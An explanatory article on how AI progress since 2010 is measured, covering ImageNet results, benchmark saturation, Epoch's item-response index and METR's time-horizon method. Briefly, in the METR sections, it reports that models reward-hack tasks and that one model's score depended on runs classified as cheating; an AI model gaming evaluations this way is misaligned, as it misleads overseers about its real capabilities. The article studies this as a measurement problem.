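# Is AI progress slowing? The evidence since 2010 and the difficulty of measuring general intelligence

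## What it would mean for AI progress to slow

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, translating text, proving theorems and writing software. Since 2012 most of its advances have come from one family of methods, deep learning. People who study the field disagree about whether progress has slowed, held steady or sped up since the early years of deep learning. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "slowing" means, because the same record can count as a slowdown or a speed-up depending on what one measures and how one draws the graph.

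### Neural networks, training and tests

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, combines them and passes on a result. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one affects the other. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. They run examples through it, compare its output with the desired output, and use an algorithm to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network also gives good answers on examples it wasn't trained on.

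Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how the first layers of an image model may learn to pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may learn to combine these into patterns such as faces. The model learns these patterns as training adjusts its weights, without a programmer specifying them.

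Most of the current debate about the pace of AI progress concerns language models, which are networks that take in text and produce text. Developers train them in stages, starting with the broadest, pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. One method used in the later, narrower stages is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Reasoning models, the first of which appeared in September 2024, are language models trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

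Reasoning models changed what developers pay for. Over the previous decade, gains had come largely from more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Reasoning models also need a lot of inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering or acting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains during 2025 came increasingly from the later training stages and from inference compute, and less from model size alone. Someone who watched only pretraining that year could have judged the pace of progress differently from someone who watched the finished systems.

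Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier is the most capable models in existence at a given date, but public benchmark records mostly cover the released ones. The difference can matter, as when an experimental OpenAI model that the company had not released reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, on the blog Second Thoughts, researchers therefore keep moving to harder tests whose scores are not comparable with the old ones, which leaves them unable to draw a long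 trend line.

### Three quantities

To say that AI progress has slowed is to compare two rates of change. Calculating those rates requires choosing a quantity to measure, a scale for its changes and a period, because the phrase "AI progress" doesn't specify any of these.

AI progress could be measured by what the best system can do, by how much capability a given amount of compute, money or researchers' time produces, or by how much AI affects production, jobs, science or crime. These measures can change at different rates.

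Suppose the record score on a benchmark rises by ten points every year, but the training run behind each new record costs $100 million in the first year, $300 million in the second and $900 million in the third. The cost per point therefore rises from $10 million to $30 million to $90 million. Analysts could correctly call this steady progress or a slowdown, depending on whether they measure progress per year or per dollar.

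The return can also improve while the frontier does not advance. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". This cannot advance the frontier directly, because the stronger model must already exist, but it makes strong performance much cheaper. Researchers use the term "algorithmic efficiency" for the reduction in compute that better methods allow at a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates it separately from the speed at which capabilities rise, which is right because the two have different causes.

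AI's effects in the world follow its capabilities only loosely. Second Thoughts recalls that by 2018 language models had beaten the human score on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Test results do not reliably predict usefulness in practice, a general problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". The report found no overall effect on employment in the early evidence, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. AI agents, systems that act over many steps with limited supervision, still fail in roughly one attempt in three, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. An agent that fails this often may set a new high score, but somebody still has to check all of its work.

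AI can also change how people work without a jump in test scores. In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, Gregory Lewis (2026) gives the example of coding agents, which changed the way many programmers work while scores on coding tests followed their earlier trend. He adds that economic measures also differ from one another, since the revenue and investment of AI companies are growing roughly exponentially while any effect on employment remains hard to see.

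### The ImageNet contest

The well-documented results of the ImageNet contest show how much the apparent pace of progress depends on the scale and period chosen. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million images that people labelled by hand in more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 its makers ran an annual contest on a part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Every team trained on the same data and faced the same hidden test set, which, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), made methods directly comparable on a larger scale than ever before.

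*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, explains why an entry may give five labels for each test image. Each image has only one official label, but a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The entry is counted as correct on an image if any of its five labels matches the official one. Top-5 error is the share of test images on which none of the five matches.

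The winners of the first two years relied on visual features that engineers had designed by hand. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, competing as SuperVision, entered a deep neural network, later called AlexNet, with 60 million adjustable numbers. Its error was 16.4%. The runner-up, which still used the older methods, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the winning figure of the year before. The older methods had stalled in the same year that the contest saw its largest improvement. A year later the vast majority of entries used deep networks, and the deep-learning period is usually dated from the 2012 result.

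The organisers' account gives the winning error rates up to 2014 for entries that used only the training data provided. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which describes that year's winning entry, a combination of several very deep networks.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
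|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |

The error rate fell by three times as many percentage points in 2012 as in 2015. But the 2015 drop was proportionally larger, removing nearly half of the remaining error, compared with a little over a third in 2012. Between those two years, progress therefore slowed when measured in percentage points and sped up when measured as a ratio, though not quite smoothly on either scale.

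The better scale depends on the use. A company that sorts a million photographs cares about the total number of mistakes, of which the 2012 step eliminated about 94,000 and the 2015 step about 31,000. Somebody who wants to leave the system unattended cares how long it runs between mistakes. That went from one error in four images to one in six in 2012, and from one in 15 to one in 28 in 2015. Using percentages does not help much, because the result depends on whether one counts errors or correct answers. Counted in correct answers, the 2012 step is an improvement of 13% and the 2015 step an improvement of 3%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which reported an error of 4.94% some months before the 2015 contest, described its advance over the 2014 winner in the same sentence as 1.7% better and as a relative improvement of about 26%.

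That result was also the first to beat the error rate of about 5% that researchers usually quote for a trained human, although *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits the 2015 contest winner. The table has only one entry a year, so it leaves this result out and shows two drops, from 6.66% to 4.94% and then to 3.57%, as one large drop in 2015.

The verdict also depends on the period chosen. Progress looks close to a standstill if only 2010 and 2011 are counted, and it looks slower on both scales from 2015 to 2017, when the winning error fell to 2.25%, a drop of 0.7 points a year, or about 21% a year. By then, however, the test was running out of room to measure improvement. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had already attributed the errors in its worst categories (letter openers, spotlights and restaurants) partly to pictures with several objects in them, where a wrong answer may reflect the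 label as much as the system. The organisers had called the data "far from saturated" in their account, but they retired the classification contest after 2017.

The 2012 step, the most famous in the series, compares results on two slightly different tests, because the categories changed between 2011 and 2012, as they had the year before. The organisers considered the figures comparable because the size of the data stayed the same. The runner-up's 26.2% supports their view, since the older methods did about as well on the new categories as on the old.

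ImageNet also shows that accuracy can rise while the computation needed for each image falls. VGG, a 19-layer network from an Oxford group whose 2014 entry had an error of 7.3%, takes 19.6 billion arithmetic operations to process one image. The more accurate 152-layer network of He and colleagues takes 11.3 billion. A chart of winning error rates would not show this reduction in computation.

### Linear scales, logarithmic scales and the word "steady"

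On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis, they stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 50 a year reaches 150, 200 and 250 in three years. This makes a straight line on a linear axis, although the yearly growth rate falls from 50% to 33% to 25%. If the quantity grows by 50% a year instead, it reaches 150, 225 and 338. This is exponential growth, which doubles the quantity in a fixed time and makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If the growth rate itself rises, say from 50% to 75% to 100%, the quantity reaches 150, 263 and 525, and the line bends upward even on a logarithmic axis.

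People who call AI progress steady usually mean that compute, spending, or the length of the tasks that models can complete grows by a constant percentage each year, so its doubling time stays the same. For example, the newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, could complete programming tasks that take a person about two seconds, while GPT-5, from 2025, could complete tasks that take around three hours. That is 5,400 times as long, or between 12 and 13 doublings. On a linear axis, the last doubling alone accounts for half the height of the graph. Progress in this sense slows when the doubling time gets longer, even if the gain in hours is larger every year.

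The exception is indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which "steady" progress means a constant number of points a year. The research group Epoch AI uses many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each model on this index. Lewis argues that the index's nearly straight line and the steep curve of task length show essentially the same trend, with the vertical axis transformed.

A score with a ceiling cannot keep rising by the same number of points every year. If the ImageNet winners had kept cutting their error by 9.4 points a year after 2012, it would have fallen below zero in 2014. The yearly gains in points had to shrink, so the smaller gains are not evidence that the research was slowing.

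A harder problem is that error rates don't directly measure what most people care about, such as how well machines see. An error rate has a true zero and a clear unit, but no one knows how much better machines see when it falls by a point. Scores are better for ranking systems than for measuring the gaps between them. The ImageNet organisers tried two other scoring rules, one of which penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more heavily than confusing two breeds of dog, and all the rules ranked the entries in the same order. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues against reading more than order into most benchmarks. Their designers choose which tasks to include and may have chosen many of similar difficulty, so a ten-point gain early on can represent quite different progress from a ten-point gain later.

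There are broadly four views. Forecasters who extend long trend lines tend to think progress is steady, meaning a constant doubling time or a constant number of index points a year. Sceptics about language models, and analysts who stress the growing cost of each gain, think it is slowing. Epoch AI and many people at the leading AI companies think it has sped up, and Epoch's index places the change in 2024. Others, including Lewis, say nobody can measure the pace yet. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives that view some support, arguing that artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition and is a flawed concept.

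## How combined test scores and task length measure progress

The ImageNet contest gave researchers eight years of roughly comparable scores, but newer tests stop being useful much sooner. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

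Scores on other hard tests have also climbed within a single year. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) gives figures from 2025 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, and for GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score |
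|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% (start of 2025) | about 25% (later in 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | about 75% (December 2024) | 85% (later in 2025) |

No single test of this kind can cover a decade, because one hard enough for the models of 2026 gives all the early models zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that GPT-2 was far more capable than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath.

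The tests also contain mistakes, which people often discover only when models do well enough that someone examines the remaining failures. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The two Tier 4 scores in the table therefore come from slightly different tests.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in existing software, had worse flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these had test cases that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that fixed every fault correctly might still score only about 84%. The audit also found that frontier models had seen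 some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch rated it "Flawed".

Researchers have two main ways to build a long series from these short ones. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into an index, and the research nonprofit METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

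### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch's index combines benchmark scores using item response theory, a branch of statistics used for exams. If one class sits an easy paper and another sits a hard one, their raw marks cannot be compared. But if some pupils sit both papers, their marks show how much harder the second one is, and a statistician can then put everybody on one scale. Item response theory does this by estimating each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who answered what correctly. The index treats models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions.

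*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method. (Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the work and supplied two of its five authors.) It predicts the score of a model on a benchmark from three numbers: the model's ability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and the benchmark's discrimination α, which determines how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%:

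score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the score is 50%. The table below shows the scores of four imaginary models on two tests that both have a discrimination of 1.

| Ability of the model | Score on an easy test (difficulty 0) | Score on a hard test (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
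| 3 | 95% | 50% |

Each model is one unit better than the last. These equal steps add 23, 15 and 7 percentage points on the easy test, where progress appears to be slowing, and 7, 15 and 23 points on the hard test, where it appears to be speeding up. As with ImageNet, shrinking gains near a test's ceiling are not evidence of a slowdown. Higher discrimination strengthens the effect. With a value of 2, the scores on the easy test would be 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%, and the test would be close to useless after two steps.

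The method's estimates for real models show how much a saturated test can understate progress. It estimates the ability of GPT-4, from March 2023, at 1.60 and that of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 2.65, on a scale that gives an older common-sense test called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The formula then predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a test with the same discrimination but a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%.

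The researchers estimated these numbers from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible pairings had scores, because few laboratories run new models on old tests or old models on new ones. Tests that models have in common make it possible to put them all on one scale. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, then B links both models and all three tests. The researchers left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, then adjusted every ability, difficulty and discrimination until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They did not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not assume that abilities rise steadily over time.

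The test scores don't determine where zero lies on this scale or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, and so all the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling the abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination has no effect on the predictions either. Somebody therefore has to pick two fixed points, as with a temperature scale. The original method uses the WinoGrande benchmark to set the scale, and the published index uses two models. In the table that Epoch AI compiled in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150. They are the only two models without an uncertainty interval, as expected for fixed points.

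### What an index point means

Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the choice of numbers was arbitrary, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. If Epoch had chosen 0 and 20 instead, the percentage would have been impossible to calculate. Gaps between scores are more useful for judging whether the pace of progress has changed, because a gap twice as large as another stays twice as large whichever two models Epoch uses to set the scale. This comparison still depends on the logistic formula. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, and steady progress might then look like a speed-up.

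The original estimates put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the 20 index points between them equal about 0.84 of the older units. On a test with a discrimination of 1, a gain of that size would raise a score from 50% to 70%.

A single number also leaves out the ways in which models differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats ability as one quantity, but acknowledges that it isn't and checks where the assumption fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than its overall ability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If a company worked only on coding, the change in its index score could therefore depend on how many coding tests Epoch includes.

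The index is least reliable at the two ends of its range. When a benchmark is new and nearly every model fails it, the scores all lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and the method tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. Scores for early models can be very uncertain. StableLM, a small language model from April 2023, has 54 points with a 90% interval from 33 to 72. The intervals at the frontier are narrower but still too wide to rank the leaders. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had 162.5 points and GPT-5.5 Pro, released that April, had 161.7, each with an interval about six points wide. The index can still show that the models of 2026 are well ahead of those of 2024. It covers released models, while Anthropic's own version, the AECI, also includes some that the company has not released.

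### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) avoids the problem of the missing unit by using time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed describing a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. People often misread this as the time the model can keep working. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

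The method needs tasks that range from trivial to very long. Second Thoughts describes how METR combined several existing sets of tasks. The set with the shortest tasks has 66 single steps that each take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest set, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Another task is to write software that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies without counting any of them twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and the average time for an expert is 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to METR's records.

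METR then pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that there are typically about four attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which treats doubling and halving alike, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

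The model gets six attempts at each task. It works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. A program scores the result, and staff then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model. If p is the chance of success and t the length of the task in human time, METR's formula is:

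log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The number a stands for the model's overall strength, and b for how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling in length cuts the odds by the same factor, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Epoch's index uses a similar formula. The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on the time people need, whereas Epoch works it out from the models' scores.

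### The gap between 50% and 80%

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tested in late 2025 on METR's original suite, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

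The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, or about 3.4 doublings longer. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over that range, so each doubling of task length cuts them by about a third. The curve therefore slopes gently, predicting success on 73% of attempts at 54 minutes, 64% at 1 hour 48 minutes and 54% at 3 hours 36 minutes. If each doubling halved the odds instead, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 72 minutes.

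The 50% horizon was the highest METR had measured up to then, but the 80% horizon from the same test runs was about the same as for older models. METR says the two trends are very similar over the longer run, so the mismatch is a reason not to infer much about the pace of progress from any one model. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

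A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on an individual task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

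The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises METR's tasks but calls the premise flawed because it uses the time an expert needs as a measure of a problem's difficulty. Copying out a long list takes hours but no insight, while a riddle that takes a minute may defeat most people. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people and chose them in a biased way. METR itself thinks its times probably overstate how long ordinary work takes, because the people it hires lack the background a regular employee would have.

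Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis can test part of this. They used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for the models, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people take. Overall, human time was a good guide to difficulty, which is a fair reply to Marcus for these software tasks. But difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes three.

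Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and the best models had reached about 40 minutes by the start of 2025, which means that much of the growth between them was in the easier range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their evidence suggests that a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, even though horizons are measured in a natural unit.

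Epoch's index offers a check from outside METR's suite. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its ability estimates with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found that the estimates accounted for 85% of the variation between models. In that fit, a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a rise of about 0.19 units in estimated ability, or roughly four or five points on the present index. The two methods largely agree on which models are better, but they could both miss the same aspects of ability because both depend heavily on tasks that a program can score.

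### New tasks and a corrected mistake

A model's estimated time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR (2026) attributed the differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

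On 3 March METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. That makes little difference to a six-year trend in which the horizon has doubled many times, but it could easily reverse the order of two models released a few months apart. Anyone comparing published horizons should check that they come from the same suite and were either all calculated before the correction or all after it.

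### Running out of long tasks

To find where a curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of the crossing, including many that the model fails. The old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the new one has 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the uncertainty interval on the old suite was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. The extra tasks narrowed the intervals, but in a progress report the next month, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated".

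Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval is wide because when a model solves nearly every task, the upper limit depends on the few it still fails, and one more success or failure can change it a lot. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The method had been a way to avoid saturation, but its own task suite became saturated in little more than a year.

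In June 2026, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored successful runs that involved what it classified as cheating. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The second figure is about 24 times the first, or more than four doublings, and is far outside the range in which METR trusts its test.

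Either rule is defensible. A model that cheats has not done the job, which is a good reason to count the run as a failure. But it might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case 11.3 hours understates its ability. METR (2026) says that the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats such runs. It also discloses that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The confidence intervals on Epoch's index wouldn't reveal cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161 on that index, with an interval of about six points, but the interval reflects only chance variation in the scores and is calculated as if the successes were genuine.

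### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new set of measurements covering publicly available models and the abilities that matter for AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

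Longer tasks make it possible to measure further progress, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of professional work and yield only one data point, and some of the attempts may fail. As tasks get longer, METR will probably have to rely more on estimates of human time, as it already did for 29% of the tasks in its previous suite.

The open-ended tasks raise a different difficulty, because a program can't score them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The update did find that some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can score.

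## The case that progress has been steady since 2010

Forecasters who call progress steady rely mainly on long exponential trends, such as those in METR's November update, and treat individual models as scatter around them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's 50% time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. These forecasters think it is a mistake to judge the trend by the latest release, whether that release is alarming or disappointing.

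Observers can disagree about how large an advance a single release is. In the autumn of 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The blogger Zvi quotes him in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and recommends the model for difficult, complex or long tasks, but finds it not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Both could be right, because two models can do equally well on easy work and differ on hard work. *The Fabled Fable 5*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, presents an earlier model in the same line as part of steady progress, calling it a bit above trend and predicting that the trends will roughly hold.

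### Rates before deep learning took over

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives rates of improvement in several areas of computing. Most of the data predate deep learning.

| Field | Rate of improvement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | about 50 Elo points a year | four decades |
| Go programs | about one stone a year | three decades |
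| Factoring large numbers | about 5.5 more digits a year | two decades |
| Some mixed integer programming (optimisation with whole numbers) | speed roughly doubled each year | several software versions |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that meet a set of logical conditions) | 5–15% a year | competitions of 2007 to 2011 |

Elo points measure playing strength based on game results. A program rated 50 points above another should score about 57% against it, and one rated 500 points above should score about 95%. In Go, handicaps are measured in stones, the extra pieces the weaker player places on the board before the game starts.

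These steady rates depend on well-chosen scales. A number with 5.5 more digits is about 300,000 times larger, so the factoring record would rise almost vertically on an ordinary axis, but it is close to a straight line on a graph of digit counts. Computing power grew ten-thousand-fold over the same two decades, and Grace could not tell how much of the record this growth explained. In chess and Go, better hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress.

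Grace found that improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years. Progress in chess had been smooth since the 1960s, except in the last five years of the data, but the satisfiability figure averages gains that varied widely between problems. Progress looked weakest in machine learning, with "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy" over recent decades, although some vision tasks had lately sped up. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace co-founded, notes that by 2017 observers generally saw faster progress in machine learning.

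Grace distrusted the percentages because an extra point of accuracy arguably adds more to the usefulness of translation software at 90% than at 30%. She also warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when researchers use the measures to guide their work. Her rates therefore probably overstate progress in computing in general.

### Speech, games and translation

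Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Researchers use it to score speech recognisers by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft replaced part of an older system with a deep network and cut the error rate on a standard test set from 23.6% to 16.1%. IBM reached 8.0% in 2015. Microsoft reported about 5.9% in October 2016, roughly the rate it had measured for professional transcribers, and 5.1% in August 2017, which matched IBM's lower estimate of the human error rate.

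After the 2011 jump, this record fits the steady view well. The error fell by about 16% a year until 2015 and by about 20% a year from then until 2017. Measured in percentage points, the decline slowed from about 2 a year to about 1.5. But the switch to deep networks in 2011 had removed nearly a third of the error in one step, equal to about two years' progress at the later pace.

Progress in games was less even. In 2015 DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, published DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them, but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must do many things correctly before earning any points. On a larger set of 57 games, DQN's median score was 79% of the human score. Its successor Rainbow reached 223% in 2017. MuZero reached about 2,000%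 in 2019, but this large rise in the median hid a lack of progress on Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored zero, as DQN had four years earlier. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games.

The biggest jump was in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four to one in March 2016. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program, after giving it four handicap stones, according to DeepMind's January 2016 paper. At Grace's rate of one stone a year, that amounts to more than four years of progress in one system.

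Researchers score machine translation with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On a standard English-to-German test, the best older system scored 20.7 in 2014. Google's neural system reached 26.3 in 2016, and its Transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, reached 28.4 in 2017. The largest yearly gain came in 2018, when researchers at Facebook and Google reached 35.0 with the same kind of network, mainly by adding machine-made translations of a large amount of ordinary German text to the training data.

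### From GLUE to GPT-4

GLUE, released in April 2018, combined nine tests of language understanding into one score. The best baseline system scored about 70, against an estimate of 87.1 for people. Google's BERT reached 80.5 that October, and by July 2019 another model had reached 88.4. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, had already come out in May 2019. Its best baseline system scored 71.5, and people scored 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score in January 2021 with 90.3.

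Models therefore took about 15 months to reach human performance on the first test and 20 months on the second. Margondai and colleagues describe a similar pattern in more recent tests, where models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it within one to two years. This regularity is evidence for the steady view, but weaker evidence than it looks, because test designers produce part of it. SuperGLUE's designers chose tasks that were too hard for the systems of the day but not for an educated person. If designers always make new tests harder than current systems can handle by a similar margin, similar times to reach human level show only that the pace of progress has not changed by much more than that margin has.

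MMLU, released in September 2020, is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Guessing would score 25%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points a year from GPT-3 to Chinchilla and 19 a year from Chinchilla to GPT-4, which is a fairly even pace given how few models are compared.

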